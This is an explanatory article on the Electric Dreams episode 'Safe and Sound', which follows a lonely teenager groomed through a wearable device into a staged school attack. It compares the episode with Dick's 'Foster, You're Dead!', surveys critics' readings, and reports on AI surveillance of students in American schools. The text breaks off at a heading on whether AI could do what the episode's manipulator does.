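# "Safe and Sound", an episode of Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams (2018)

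## What is "Safe and Sound", and what did it take from Philip K. Dick?

"Safe and Sound" is an episode of *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams*, a science-fiction anthology series that Channel 4 and Amazon showed in 2017 and 2018. Foster Lee, a lonely teenager, moves with her mother to a city that lives in fear of terrorists. She buys the wearable device that everyone at her new school seems to want, and a friendly voice begins to talk to her through it. The rest of this paragraph contains spoilers, including the ending. The voice persuades Foster to stage a terror attack, and the government pins the attack on her mother. The speaker turns out to be a man called Ethan who works for that government, though it is easy to misremember him as a computer program.

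Manipulation means changing what someone believes or does by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, rather than by giving them reasons they could examine. Ethan does both to Foster. The short story behind the episode, Dick's "Foster, You're Dead!" (1955), also has plenty of manipulation, but of a more everyday kind, with companies frightening people into buying things.

Ronald D. Moore, who had run the series *Battlestar Galactica*, developed *Electric Dreams* with the producer Michael Dinner, and the actor Bryan Cranston was an executive producer. The series has ten stand-alone episodes of about fifty minutes, each with its own cast, writer and director. Each adapts a different piece of short fiction by Dick, the American writer whose work was also the basis for the *Blade Runner* films. Kalen Egan and Travis Sentell wrote "Safe and Sound" and Alan Taylor directed it. Annalise Basso plays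 Foster, Maura Tierney plays her mother Irene, and Connor Paolo plays Ethan. Alice Lee plays Milena, Algee Smith plays Kaveh, and Martin Donovan plays Odin.

Channel 4 showed six episodes in Britain in the autumn of 2017 and the other four the following February and March, with "Safe and Sound" ninth, on 12 March 2018. Amazon had already released all ten in America on 12 January, in a different order that put "Safe and Sound" sixth. Apple TV's *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams* listing also has it sixth. On the discussion site MetaFilter, filthy light thief (2018), in *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams*, insisted that nine was "the real episode number", but the order matters little because no plot runs from one episode to the next.

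### "Foster, You're Dead!"

Dick's story is set in 1971, sixteen years after it was published. Nearly every American family owns a bomb shelter. Manufacturers bring out a new model every year, much as car makers do, because the Soviet Union has supposedly found a way to defeat the last one. Mike Foster is a schoolboy whose family has no shelter. His father is an "anti-P", Dick's label for the few who refuse to prepare for war, and he will not contribute to the town's defences either.

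The boy suffers for this every day. Science Fiction Ruminations' *Podcast Discussion of Philip K. Dick's "Foster, You're Dead" (1955)* (2026) recounts that the children at his school practise digging, knife-making and basket-weaving to survive after an attack, and that the others snicker at Mike when he walks past. He would have no right to a place in the school shelter if a bomb fell during lessons. On the way home he passes mechanical news-vendors shouting about war and new weapons, then a public shelter with neon lights and an entrance fee he can't pay. He then comes to a showroom, where the new model has powered heating and refrigeration, an air purifier, and "three decontamination stages for food and water". Mike stares at it, talks to the salesmen and imagines sleeping inside it every night.

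His father thinks the fear is a way to sell things. Den of Geek's *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams Episode 9 Review* quotes the key lines from Dick's text. The father says salesmen always knew that "the way to sell things was to create anxiety in people", and later yells that "they're scaring us to keep the wheels going", because nobody in charge wants another depression. In his view, the shelters exist to keep factories busy, and any protection they give is incidental.

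But his son's misery wears him down, and he buys the latest model, on an instalment plan according to The World Dick Made's *Foster, You're Dead*. Mike finally gets to sit inside a shelter of his own. Within days, news comes that the Soviets have a new weapon, a pellet that bores through the ground, and that every existing shelter is useless against it without an "adapter", which costs extra. The family cannot afford it, and the shelter goes back to the dealer.

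The adapter is the cleverest thing in the story. A shelter is considered safe only until a new enemy weapon is announced, and customers can't check whether the announcement is true. So the family can never finish paying for safety.

Mike slips into the showroom and hides in the shelter that used to be his. The staff drag him out kicking and screaming, and he wanders through the streets at Christmas. The story ends with a sign that reads "Peace on earth, good will to men, public shelter, admission 50¢".

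### The headline and the shelter trade

Dick later explained that the story came from a newspaper headline in which the President suggested that Americans would take better care of their bomb shelters if they had to buy them instead of getting them from the government. The idea enraged him. He wrote that by the same logic, every citizen ought to have "a submarine, a jet fighter, and so forth". He wanted to show how cruel authorities can be about human life, and "how they can think in terms of dollars, not people". He didn't name the President or give a date, but he had finished the story by the end of 1953. If he remembered correctly, he probably meant Dwight Eisenhower, who took office that January.

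The joke was closer to government policy than it may seem now. Thomas Bishop's *The Struggle to Sell Survival* (2019), a history of the American home-shelter business, traces commercial involvement in civil defence to 1951, when the government set up the Federal Civil Defense Administration. In 1954 a New Yorker called J. R. Sanchez started a shelter company, toured the state with an all-aluminium trailer and told officials that they really needed "good salesmen". The agency's director endorsed the trailer as a way to teach "the ease of home survival". After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Eisenhower's officials turned from public projects to do-it-yourself protection. Their pamphlets and exhibitions all carried the message that families with private shelters stood a better chance than those without.

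The real boom in shelters came six years after Dick's story appeared. In a televised address on the Berlin crisis in July 1961, President Kennedy urged citizens to protect their families. Within weeks the Federal Housing Administration was letting households refinance their homes to pay for shelters costing up to $10,000, and swimming-pool companies and car dealers were setting up as survival specialists. Mike's father would have agreed with Frank Norton, who owned a shelter firm in Chicago and said, "My best salesmen are named Khrushchev and Kennedy."

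The shelter business then collapsed. Norton's company was gone by the end of 1962, and Bishop reports that some six hundred shelter firms filed for bankruptcy over about two years. Customers accused the salesmen of profiteering and preying on frightened people. One man wrote to the Office of Civil Defense to ask why he should buy "a tomb for the wife and kid". Dick had foreseen the sales pitch, but not that most Americans would refuse it, as they did from 1961 to 1963. In his fictional 1971, almost everybody pays, and the person who refuses is the town eccentric.

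Other writers of the period were just as scornful. In *Nuclear Holocausts*, a survey of fiction about atomic war, Brians finds that authors who wrote about shelters of a realistic size often satirised them, and that few took civil defence seriously as protection. One of his examples is Gina Berriault's novel *The Descent* (1960), in which a professor loses his career after his daughter pleads in public for disarmament, and ends up in a construction job created by an ever-growing race to build shelters. Dick's version differs because he tells the story from the point of view of a child, the person on whom the advertising works best.

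In 1958 Dick told the editor Anthony Boucher that the story was "about my best". That same year the Soviet weekly *Ogonek*, which printed about a million and a half copies, ran a translation without asking him, and he remarked that he now had more readers in the USSR than at home. A friend recalled that Dick found out when he heard a radio discussion of the magazine's lead story, recognised it as his own, and thought he was hallucinating. In the episode, sixty years later, Foster Lee similarly doubts whether a voice only she can hear is real.

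### From the shelter to the Dex

Egan and Sentell moved the story to a future United States split in two along a divide the characters call the Rift. Gizmodo's *Electric Dreams' Best Episode Puts All My Parental Nightmares* describes the opening, in which Foster and Irene drive up to a border wall between East and West America, under satellites that watch everyone. Mother and daughter come from the Bubbles, low-tech communities in the West that formed after an event called the Reformation and refuse to live under the Eastern government. People in the city regard them as terrorists. According to the notes for Golden Spiral Media's podcast on the episode, Irene, a politician, has come east for a year to represent the Bubbles. Foster has to spend that year in an Eastern high school.

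Foster stands out at once. My Creative Ramblings' *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams* (2018) contrasts the two newcomers' loose, hippyish clothes with the bright futuristic outfits around them. Lessons at the school use holograms, games and the Dex, a wearable device that handles schoolwork, communication and security, and tracks its wearer. Foster says she cannot do her schoolwork without one, but Irene is appalled by the tracking. Their quarrel is better than most arguments between teenagers and parents in science fiction because both are right.

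The episode clearly borrows from Dick's story, and even uses the boy's surname as the girl's first name.

| | "Foster, You're Dead!" (1955) | "Safe and Sound" (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| The child | Mike Foster, a schoolboy | Foster Lee, fifteen or sixteen depending on the synopsis |
| The parent who objects | His father, an "anti-P" | Her mother, who speaks for the Bubbles |
| The danger | Soviet bombs and ever newer weapons | Terrorist attacks, with the Bubbles as suspects |
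| The product | A bomb shelter, with a new model each year | The Dex |
| Who buys it | The father, against his own judgement | Foster, against her mother's wishes |
| Who works on the child | Advertisers, salesmen, school | School, news, and Ethan |
| How it ends | The boy loses his shelter | The girl helps to get her mother arrested |

Critics disagree about how much of Dick's story survives in the episode. In *How Electric Dreams updates Philip K. Dick's Cold War stories*, written for The Verge, Robertson sees the same conflict between generations with "a new set of cultural anxieties", with a smartwatch replacing the bunker, propaganda about terrorism replacing inflated nuclear threats, and fear of missing out online replacing the pressure to keep up with the neighbours. In Literary Hub's *Can Speculative Short Fiction Really Work on TV?* (2018), Eric Thurm calls it the best episode of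 the season but says it "largely disregards the source material". Egan and Sentell knew that material, since they wrote the introduction to Dick's story in the 2017 tie-in collection (listed in Author Wars' *Introduction by Kalen Egan and Travis Sentell (Foster, You're Dead)*). The two critics are probably looking at different halves of the episode, since nearly everything before Foster puts on the Dex has a counterpart in Dick's story, and very little afterwards does.

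Robertson thinks a story about nuclear bunkers is too dated to film today, and expects "Safe and Sound" to age in the same way. The bunker's datedness explains why the episode replaced it with the Dex, but the two products also do opposite things for a frightened child. Mike wants walls to keep everyone else out, while Foster wants company and buys a device that gives other people access to her. Dick's manufacturers have no further use for Mike's family once the payments stop, whereas the people behind the Dex can keep learning about Foster for as long as she wears it.

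Mike's father and Irene both see through the sales talk, but he buys anyway because he cannot stand to watch his son suffer, while Irene never yields and loses her daughter's trust and then her freedom. The companies in Dick's story profit from a fear that already exists, and although no bomb falls, the Soviet weapons may still be real. Egan and Sentell confirm Irene's doubts in closing flashbacks, which show that officials manufactured the event people feared. They planned it as a false-flag attack, one staged so that someone else takes the blame, and the government then uses it to justify more security measures.

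That requires someone to carry out the attack, so the episode adds Ethan, a character with no equivalent in Dick's story. Amazon's synopsis, reprinted on SciFi Stream's *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams* page, describes him as "a friendly 'tech support' voice" and leaves open whether Foster, the girl who hears him, is imagining it. Ethan talks only to her, when she is most alone, and he has a particular task for her. Nobody speaks to Mike Foster, the boy in Dick's story, like that. The news machines shout the same headlines at the whole street, and the showroom advertises the same air filter to everyone who walks by. The salesmen do talk to him, but they have no plans for a boy without money, and they throw him out when he climbs into their merchandise.

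## How is Foster led to stage an attack, and who is speaking to her?

Ethan picks Foster because of her mother, Irene Lee, who speaks out against the Eastern government at every opportunity. The people Irene criticises want to be rid of her. Metcalf (2018), in *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams 1×09*, describes the daughter as "the weakness that can be used against her". Irene represents the Bubbles, and if her own child brought a bomb into a school, it would damage her more than any argument could. Foster would refuse if asked outright, so Ethan starts with offers of help and works up to the bomb through requests that each seem reasonable after the one before.

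### Loneliness and the Dex

Den of Geek points out that the episode opens with a Peter Gabriel song about a troubled parent and daughter. At school, Foster goes through what Golden Spiral Media calls "a series of terrible, but typical, high school mishaps". Her classmates mistrust her because she comes from the Bubbles, and more so because she has no Dex to record her movements. *How Electric Dreams Compares to Philip K. Dick's Short Stories* quotes a classmate saying, "Nobody knows where she's been." In Dick's story, the children laugh at Mike because he has no protection, whereas Foster's classmates think they need protection from her.

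Irene has good reasons to hate the Dex, but Metcalf finds her so eager "to bang the drum of freedom" that she ignores what her daughter is trying to tell her. When Irene refuses to buy a Dex, Foster goes behind her back and gets a classmate to hack in and order one. This happens before Ethan first speaks to Foster.

Foster first meets Ethan on a customer service call about setting up her new Dex. Gizmodo describes the call as extremely friendly and says that Foster turns over all her life data to the company during it, whereas Christopher East, in Vaughn and East's *Media Reviews* (2018), says that the information goes to the city. Foster gets a working Dex and a support agent who is nice to her, and she sees handing over the data as just a boring part of the setup. But it may be the most useful thing she ever gives Ethan, because a stranger would have needed weeks of conversation to learn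 as much about her.

Foster bought the Dex to fit in with her classmates, but they go on shunning and humiliating her. According to Reviews from My Couch's *All 10 episodes of 'Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams,' ranked*, people in the East laugh at her idea of slow courtship. She does have a friend, who hangs out in a library that everyone else abandoned when Dexes took over. But Golden Spiral Media calls Ethan, whose voice she hears through the Dex, her "only comfort", and it's easy to see why an attentive young man would appeal to her.

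Foster then applies Hear Gel, a substance that lets only the wearer hear the voice from the Dex. Ethan can now keep her company in a crowded corridor without anyone knowing. If others could have heard him, Irene or a teacher would eventually have asked why a technician wanted to be a teenager's confidant.

DVDfever's reviewer found Foster's friendship with Ethan unbelievable even before the twist, because no call-centre worker would talk to a customer like that "unless they wanted to lose their job". Ethan's job turns out to be talking to Foster in exactly this way.

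### The errands

Ethan next warns Foster of suspicious activity at her school and tells her how to track down the people behind it. Her first target is Kaveh, a fellow student. The favour is small, and it flatters Foster because Ethan trusts her to help catch a terrorist when everyone else suspects her of being one. Ethan learns that she will do as he asks. Spying on people also makes it harder for her to befriend them, so she becomes lonelier.

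Foster goes from spying on classmates to spying on her mother, Irene. She has heard Irene rant about the government for years, and once Ethan has taught her to look for terrorists, she can take the same rants as evidence. According to Den of Geek, she ends up believing that Irene is a terrorist who planned to sacrifice her own child for her political goals. Irene is also the adult most likely to see through Ethan, so the suspicion he plants makes Foster less likely to tell her about him.

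Finally, Ethan asks Foster to stage an attack on the school to flush out the "real" terrorists. She has been hunting for these people for some time and thinks she is protecting the school, so she goes along with a plan that sounds ridiculous when stated plainly. She makes an impressive-looking bomb and takes it in. My Creative Ramblings puts the word "bomb" in inverted commas, while Gizmodo says that Ethan convinces her to try to bomb the school and calls the result a "near-tragedy". Ethan hardly cares whether the bomb could have gone off, because it would look the same on the news.

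The authorities arrest Irene and charge her with brainwashing her daughter, Foster, into committing a bombing. Someone did do roughly that to Foster, but it wasn't Irene.

Foster becomes a ward of the state and the public face of a campaign to make everyone wear a Dex. Gizmodo's reviewer was most chilled by her lack of remorse about her mother going to jail. Ethan, now in the flesh, escorts her everywhere and "keeps her calm and happy", according to Golden Spiral Media. She has no privacy, but she does have company, which was all she wanted from the Dex.

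### Hearing voices

Foster has another reason to be afraid of the voice. Her father had a breakdown before he died, and Metcalf mentions hints that he "heard voices". In *Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams Recap*, a one-star review for Vulture, the critic Film Crit Hulk adds that her father doubted his own sanity and killed himself. On MetaFilter, the user filthy light thief remembers him as schizophrenic. Hearing a voice that no one else can hear could therefore mean that Foster is becoming ill too. Viewers can't rule this out for most of the episode either, since they hear Ethan only because she does.

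According to Golden Spiral Media, Foster starts to wonder how real Ethan is as his demands become more insistent. If a friend she could see had made the same demands, she would probably have wondered what he was after. Instead, her family history leads her to wonder whether she is losing her mind and Ethan doesn't exist, when she should be asking whether he is honest. Any sign that he does exist must then come as a huge relief, which she could easily mistake for a reason to trust him.

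Foster's doubt that Ethan is real also gives her a strong reason not to ask for help. She would have to tell someone that a voice is giving her instructions about terrorists at school, and she knows this would sound delusional because she has suspected the same thing herself. If Ethan is imaginary, telling her mother means admitting that she is becoming like her father. Telling her could also wreck Ethan's investigation if he is real, and Foster would lose the only person who is kind to her. Silence looks safer either way, so she has only Ethan to assure her that he exists.

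Descriptions of Foster's mental state vary. Apple TV describes her only as "gripped with social anxiety", while one plot summary refers to her mental illness. The MetaFilter commenter ejs thinks she is "just on the edge of sanity", because at one point she sees the words "Thank you Foster" in the sky, and Ethan could hardly have arranged for aircraft to write them at that moment. Aircraft in this future leave a lattice of coloured streaks behind them, so she may be reading a message into something that is really there. Her closing speech is also strange. She says "People need someone to trust even if they can't see them", and adds that the voice might come from a sunbeam or a tree.

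Ethan's voice was real, but the skywriting may well have been a symptom of illness. Foster can be unwell and also have somebody lying to her, and being unwell would make the lies harder for her to spot.

Foster is fifteen according to Prime Video and SciFi Stream, and sixteen according to My Creative Ramblings and Den of Geek. Either way, she is a minor, which is presumably why the state can take charge of her once her mother is in custody.

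### Who is speaking?

Ethan is a human being who manipulates Foster through a device. He walks beside her in the final scenes, and the closing flashbacks show him and Odin, Martin Donovan's character, planning how to manipulate her. The publicity didn't make this clear, since Apple TV says only that Foster finds companionship "in the most unexpected of places".

The bomb is the best clue before the ending. Filthy light thief noticed that Foster had shown no mechanical or chemical skill up to then, and concluded that somebody must be guiding her. DVDfever's reviewer probably had the same scene in mind when he complained that a girl who can "barely function as a human being" for most of the drama pulls off too much near the end. Her success is more plausible if Ethan is telling her what to do.

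His employer is harder to pin down. Golden Spiral Media introduces him as a customer service agent, other summaries call him a government agent, and the flashbacks take place inside the Simi Corporation, the company behind the Dex. Reviewers have given Odin at least four jobs:

| Source | Odin's position |
|---|---|
| Golden Spiral Media | Head of the Eastern government |
| DVDfever | Head of the school |
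| *How Electric Dreams Compares* | Ethan's supervisor |
| A commenter on MetaFilter | "Simi chairman or whatever" |

The school job looks like a mistake, since a headmaster would have no obvious reason to run a support agent inside a technology company. The other three are consistent if the company and the government are working together, and Den of Geek describes a conspiracy between government and big tech. Ethan can then be both a real support agent and a government agent.

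Several critics wish the flashbacks weren't there. East complains that they blow apart "a potentially powerful ambiguity" with clumsy explanation, and Film Crit Hulk also calls them unnecessary. The critics have a point about style, but the flashbacks with Odin show that Ethan was lying, which his appearance in person leaves open. Another MetaFilter commenter, lmfsilva, never doubted that Ethan existed, but wondered whether he was helping Foster to uncover a real terror cell run by her mother.

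The Dex lets Ethan learn from Foster's data what makes her unhappy, reach her at any hour, because she wears it all day, and choose the moments when she is most upset. He could have tried the same scheme without it, but he would have had to get close to a teenage girl, work out her troubles himself and hope that nobody noticed them together. If the Dex also reads her vital signs, as filthy light thief's comments suggest, he may know that she is frightened before she tells him. She is watched even when she lies on the grass in a park, where, as Reviews from My Couch noticed, the ants on the trees are spying devices.

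Hear Gel then keeps Foster's conversation with Ethan private. Ethan also has authority as a support agent for the Dex, which handles security for nearly everybody at the school. When he mentions suspicious activity, Foster can assume that he has seen something she hasn't. She might have reported a stranger who told her the same thing at the school gates.

Ethan still does the persuading. He can learn from the Dex that Foster is lonely, but he decides to befriend her, to start with Kaveh and to leave the bomb until last.

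### Is she fooled too easily?

Den of Geek's reviewer enjoyed the first half but thought the story weakened once Foster is "groomed as a weapon of the state", because what she comes to believe about her own mother is "just too hard a sell".

Film Crit Hulk goes further and doesn't believe Foster's final choice, though he liked the early scenes, especially the ones in which people use her without a second thought. He thinks recruiting a terrorist depends above all on getting the person to believe and to belong, until they erase themselves for a larger idea. He sees nothing like that in Foster, who stages an attack because she is "freaked out and stuff". He suspects the writers didn't believe her choice either, and brought in her father's illness to make up for that.

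Defenders of the episode mostly point to Foster's age. The reviewer at Reviews from My Couch sympathised with her because he hadn't understood liberty as a teenager either, and had believed what school taught him. My Creative Ramblings credits Annalise Basso's performance with capturing enough adolescent fear and confusion to make the betrayal believable. On MetaFilter, ejs argued that mentally stable teenagers do much stupider things "with a little egging on". If so, the father's illness is there to keep viewers unsure of what is real, as Dick so often did, and not to excuse Foster.

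Metcalf answers this best by saying the story "fits the criteria of a grooming process". Grooming means gradually building a young person's trust and dependence in order to use them. Metcalf doesn't list the criteria, but the episode shows the usual ones. Ethan chooses a lonely child who is at odds with her parent, becomes her confidant, and talks to her privately. He asks for small things before large ones, and he turns her against the person most likely to protect her. Foster never joins a terrorist cause, and as far as she knows she is working against one. Film Crit Hulk looks for a conversion because he thinks of her as a terrorist recruit, but Ethan doesn't have to give her an ideology. He only has to give her a reason to trust him, and he has been working on that since the first support call.

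This reply explains Foster's part in the bomb plot better than it explains her turn against her mother. Foster grew up in the Bubbles and has known her mother, Irene, all her life, so she has far more evidence about Irene than about Ethan. The episode has only fifty minutes to overturn that evidence, and Den of Geek is right that the change comes quickly.

Once Foster has taken the bomb into school, she has a powerful motive to believe the lie that her mother is guilty. Otherwise, she would have to accept that she terrified a building full of children for nothing, on the word of a man she had never met. Believing the lie lets her see herself as a heroine and Ethan as her friend.

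## What does the episode say about surveillance and fear?

Foster's bomb leads to a law that makes everyone wear a Dex. Until then, people in the East had worn one by choice, though Foster was treated badly at school for not wearing one. According to Gizmodo, the lie about the bomb makes technology companies richer, erodes citizens' rights and creates enough new distrust to keep the cycle going.

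The episode presents fear and surveillance as a cycle. News reports and school checkpoints constantly remind people that terrorists may attack, so they buy the Dex for protection. Once they wear it, the Simi Corporation knows where they go and can talk to them at any hour, which Odin and Ethan use to stage an attack. The attack seems to prove that the city needs more security, and the government makes the Dex compulsory. In Dick's story, people buy the shelter "adapter" because of a weapon the Soviets have supposedly built, but in the episode the people who offer the protection also stage the attack.

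The law would probably benefit Simi mainly by preventing customers from ever giving up their Dexes, whatever they later learned about them. DVDfever says that as many people own a Dex as own a mobile phone today, so making it compulsory would sell relatively few new ones in the city.

The government gets rid of Irene, and anyone who shares her opinions now sounds like they support a woman who turned her child into a bomber. It also gets records on the few people who had kept out of its files. Satellites already monitor everyone, but they could not have shown Odin that the girl in the car at the border was lonely.

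Odin apparently still needs legislation, so he has to care what the public thinks, which would explain why such a powerful government uses a fake bomb. Gizmodo points to signs that the two halves of the country still share a political system, and Irene has come to the city as a representative.

### Why people want the Dex

Gizmodo calls the East an "opt-in autocracy", and Foster joins it for the sake of her schoolwork and her classmates' approval. The reviewer's daughter had just been given an activity tracker for Christmas, which she wanted because other children had them, not out of fear. She now likes counting her steps and the coins she earns.

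The East is also much more cheerful than the usual police state. Reviews from My Couch notes that people wear bright colours instead of the drab Communist fashions one might expect, and calls this "the illusion of variety". On MetaFilter, ejs admired the candy-coloured self-driving cars and laughed at the rusty old Prius in which Foster and Irene arrive. In his Vulture recap, Film Crit Hulk found the line "It's okay to have fun here!" totally disingenuous, though it was one of the few he liked. The line is partly true, because lessons in the East look much more fun than whatever Foster did in the Bubbles.

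In her closing speech, Foster says, "Safety and comfort might not be the same thing, but people do need both." The Dex appeals to her mostly because it comforts her, and she looks for terrorists only after Ethan brings them up.

School keeps the fear going for everyone else. Students go through security screening every morning, and the authorities can shut the building and divide it into sections by remote control. Nick Joy, who reviewed the episode for Sci-Fi Bulletin, noticed that the school tells students these measures make it a safer and more enjoyable place to learn. A child who hears this every day also learns that somebody wants to kill her. The checkpoints don't stop the only bomb we know a student brings in, presumably because the people in charge of security wanted it there.

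### What critics made of the politics

Den of Geek's reviewer liked the first half's question of when technology that keeps children safe begins to oppress them. The reviewer compares it to "Arkangel", a *Black Mirror* episode in which a mother has a tracking implant put into her daughter. In *The more human episodes hold up 'Philip K. Dick's Electric Dreams'*, Schroeder says "Safe and Sound" takes "Arkangel" to "a terrifying conclusion". However, the mother in "Arkangel" does the tracking, while Irene, the mother in "Safe and Sound", fights it.

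Den of Geek's reviewer could not accept the "mass conspiracy between government and big tech". The reviewer thought healthy scepticism about politicians and companies was fine, but worried that a drama confirming such an enormous plot could encourage the many people who already refuse to believe any news and prefer conspiracy theories.

Den of Geek objects to the idea of a government bombing its own school, and there are two possible replies. On MetaFilter, ejs calls the episode a story about "a corporatist government manipulating the populace to its own ends", and thinks this describes real life whatever one's politics. Gizmodo more specifically compares the compulsory Dex to PRISM, the programme through which American intelligence collected internet users' data from technology companies. PRISM is a good precedent for a government using a company's data, but not for the bombing that Den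 of Geek objects to.

The closing flashbacks make the problem worse because they prove Irene right with a private conversation that nobody in the city could have overheard. Viewers learn that the official story is false, but not how an ordinary person might have found out, or how to tell Irene's suspicions from a crank's.

Film Crit Hulk makes this complaint more harshly, saying the episode stokes "false-flag paranoia nonsense that's best left to Infowars". Alex Jones, who founded the Infowars website, told his audience that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School was staged, and people who believed him harassed the parents of murdered children. That history makes a school an especially bad setting for Egan and Sentell's fake attack.

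His main objection is about race. The Bubbles are in Middle America and Foster is a fresh-faced white Midwesterner, yet her neighbours treat her as a likely terrorist. He thinks stories like this let white viewers imagine themselves as the oppressed, while leaving the people who really face such suspicion out of the future. The MetaFilter user filthy light thief, who otherwise admired the episode, agreed that it was "sneakily offensive".

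In the same discussion, ejs replied that the episode isn't trying to portray the experience of a racial minority. If Foster weren't white, ejs argued, it would become a different story, perhaps one worth telling, about people of colour helping white supremacists to oppress them. That is a fair account of what the writers intended, but Film Crit Hulk is right that they borrowed the border checks and the whispering classmates from the experience of racial minorities. Neither of them mentions Kaveh, the first student Ethan asks Foster to investigate, who has an Iranian name and is played by a Black actor. A white girl spies on him because a voice tells her he is suspicious, which is closer to how suspicion works in America than most of what happens to Foster.

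The viewer filthy light thief quotes Robby Soave, who wrote in the libertarian magazine *Reason* that the episode "has a bunch of specifically libertarian axes to grind". Given the magazine, he may have meant it as a compliment. Reviews from My Couch, which ranks the episode first of the ten, praises it as a warning about "statist thought". Filthy light thief strongly disagreed with Soave and asked whether he had missed that the manipulator is a company, which uses a child to sell more of its products. Filthy light thief didn't want anyone tracking children so closely, whether or not they worked for the government.

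Neither the commercial reading nor the political one fully explains the episode. A company that only wanted to sell more Dexes would have no reason to jail Irene, and a story aimed only at the state would not need a customer service agent. Dick's story also combines the two, since a President's remark provoked him into writing about salesmen.

Gizmodo and Literary Hub both call it the best episode of the season, for different reasons. Gizmodo's reviewer, a parent, found it "utterly plausible" and couldn't stop thinking about it for two weeks. Eric Thurm at Literary Hub is tired of television that warns viewers about their phones, and prefers stories about how people behave when technology pushes them together. He likes "Safe and Sound" for its interest in the mind of a teenage girl from a "hippie, Luddite background". Joy gave it seven out of ten and thought its allegory "very on the nose",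 which even its admirers tend to concede.

### AI monitoring in real schools

In January 2018, filthy light thief guessed that something like the episode could happen within ten years. Nearly nine years later, thousands of American school districts use software to monitor what students write. In an Associated Press investigation, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) describes how programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert search school accounts and devices for signs that children may hurt themselves or others. The software can immediately alert school staff and the police.

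Gaggle alone covers more than 5.8 million students and scans their emails, documents, chats and images, according to Cai (2026) in *Beyond the Classroom*. Students write very private things there. Bryan and Lurye (2025), reporting for the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, found one who had asked a search engine "Why does my boyfriend hit me?" and a gay teenager who had described his homophobic parents in an online diary. Such material would have been very useful to Ethan, and he might have been able to get it without a job at Simi. When the reporters asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records, they accidentally received almost 3,500 sensitive student documents. Anyone with the link could read them without a password, according to *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*.

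The monitoring usually follows students home, as the Dex follows Foster. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of the fourteen companies they could find that provide it. Twelve said they monitor students around the clock, and ten said they use AI to flag what students do. Only six mentioned a team of people who check the flags. Two said their own staff respond to crises, which can include calling the police.

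Students can't always refuse monitoring. In Marana, Arizona, they can turn down the school's laptop but must open a school-managed Google account, which the district monitors with three products. Dunn (2026) describes in *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* how a boy there was at home drafting an email to a teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school, read it aloud to his mother, and deleted it. The principal called within the hour. The school suspended him, and his family is suing. He had a clean record and had never sent or saved the joke.

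Companies don't usually publish how often their alerts are wrong, so the best figures come from districts that kept count. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle's software produced more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and Lurye found that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. Homework caused over 200 of the false alarms. One student set off an alert by editing a friend's college essay containing the words "mental health". In Vancouver, about one student in ten was the subject of an alert within a year, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school it was about one in four, including a girl who wrote a short story with a mildly violent scene.

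Two false alarms out of three might be acceptable for preventing suicides if a false alarm only led to a chat with a counsellor. A counsellor in Vancouver said she was glad of the alerts because they helped her meet students she didn't know. But in Tennessee, where the law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, officers arrested a thirteen-year-old the same morning she made an offensive joke to friends in a school chat. Her mother says that officers strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations.

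The software's benefits are harder to measure. Officials in Lawrence say it detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) states that the company helped to save 1,088 lives in the 2024–25 school year, during which it made 26,855 emergency calls and sent 455,348 alerts about questionable content. EdSurge's *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (2025) notes that such claims rest on the companies' internal data and that there is little evidence that the services work. The alerts may well have saved some children's lives, but nobody outside the companies can check how many.

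Cameras can cause the same kind of trouble. In Baltimore in 2025, AI software flagged a bag of chips as a possible weapon, according to Ray and Boitey's *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (2026). A school officer checked the alert and saw that there was no threat, but the principal had already called the police, who pointed guns at sixteen-year-old Taki Allen, made him kneel and handcuffed him. Education Week's *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos* (2025) reports that the developer, Omnilert, insisted the system had "functioned as intended".

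Part of the episode's loop exists in real life. Fear sells these products. ZeroEyes, which makes software to detect guns, started in 2018 after the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, which happened a month after Amazon released "Safe and Sound". One Florida school district gave students' grades and attendance data to the police, who used them to list possible future criminals, until protests persuaded the school board to stop. Surveillance can also isolate children, as it isolates Foster. Ray and Boitey report that students who feel watched are less likely to trust the adults at school or tell them about problems at home.

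But no company or school in the reporting staged an attack to sell more software, as Odin does, and the shootings that make parents want such software are real. The Tennessee girl, the boy in Marana and Taki Allen were harmed by mistaken alarms and by adults who overreacted to them, taking a joke for a threat or calling the police over a bag of chips. Better software could prevent some of those mistakes, but Ethan is dangerous because he understands Foster so well, and better software would only have made his job easier.

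Opponents of the real systems have also had more success than Irene. In August 2025, nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district over its surveillance. The district denies violating anyone's rights. It had signed a $162,000 contract with Gaggle in 2023 and let it lapse in the summer of 2025, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. It then quietly moved to a similar service. When student journalists asked for records of the switch, the district delayed for months. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that a federal judge ordered the district to hand over the records and pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees. A jury will hear the main case in January 2027.

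The closest thing to a staged threat in any of these accounts involves a device that listens for gunshots and cries for help in school bathrooms. A student hacked one at his school, turned it into a live eavesdropping bug and made it report gunfire that had never happened. Motorola, which makes the device, fixed the flaw with an update.

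## Could an AI system do today what Ethan does?

Ethan has to change what Foster believes, use her personal data, become her confidant and get her to do something dangerous. Today's chatbots are good at changing beliefs, and some teenagers already confide in them. Personal data seems to help chatbots less than viewers of the episode might expect. Nobody knows whether a chatbot could talk someone like Foster into taking a bomb to school, because testing it would be unethical.

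### Changing what someone believes

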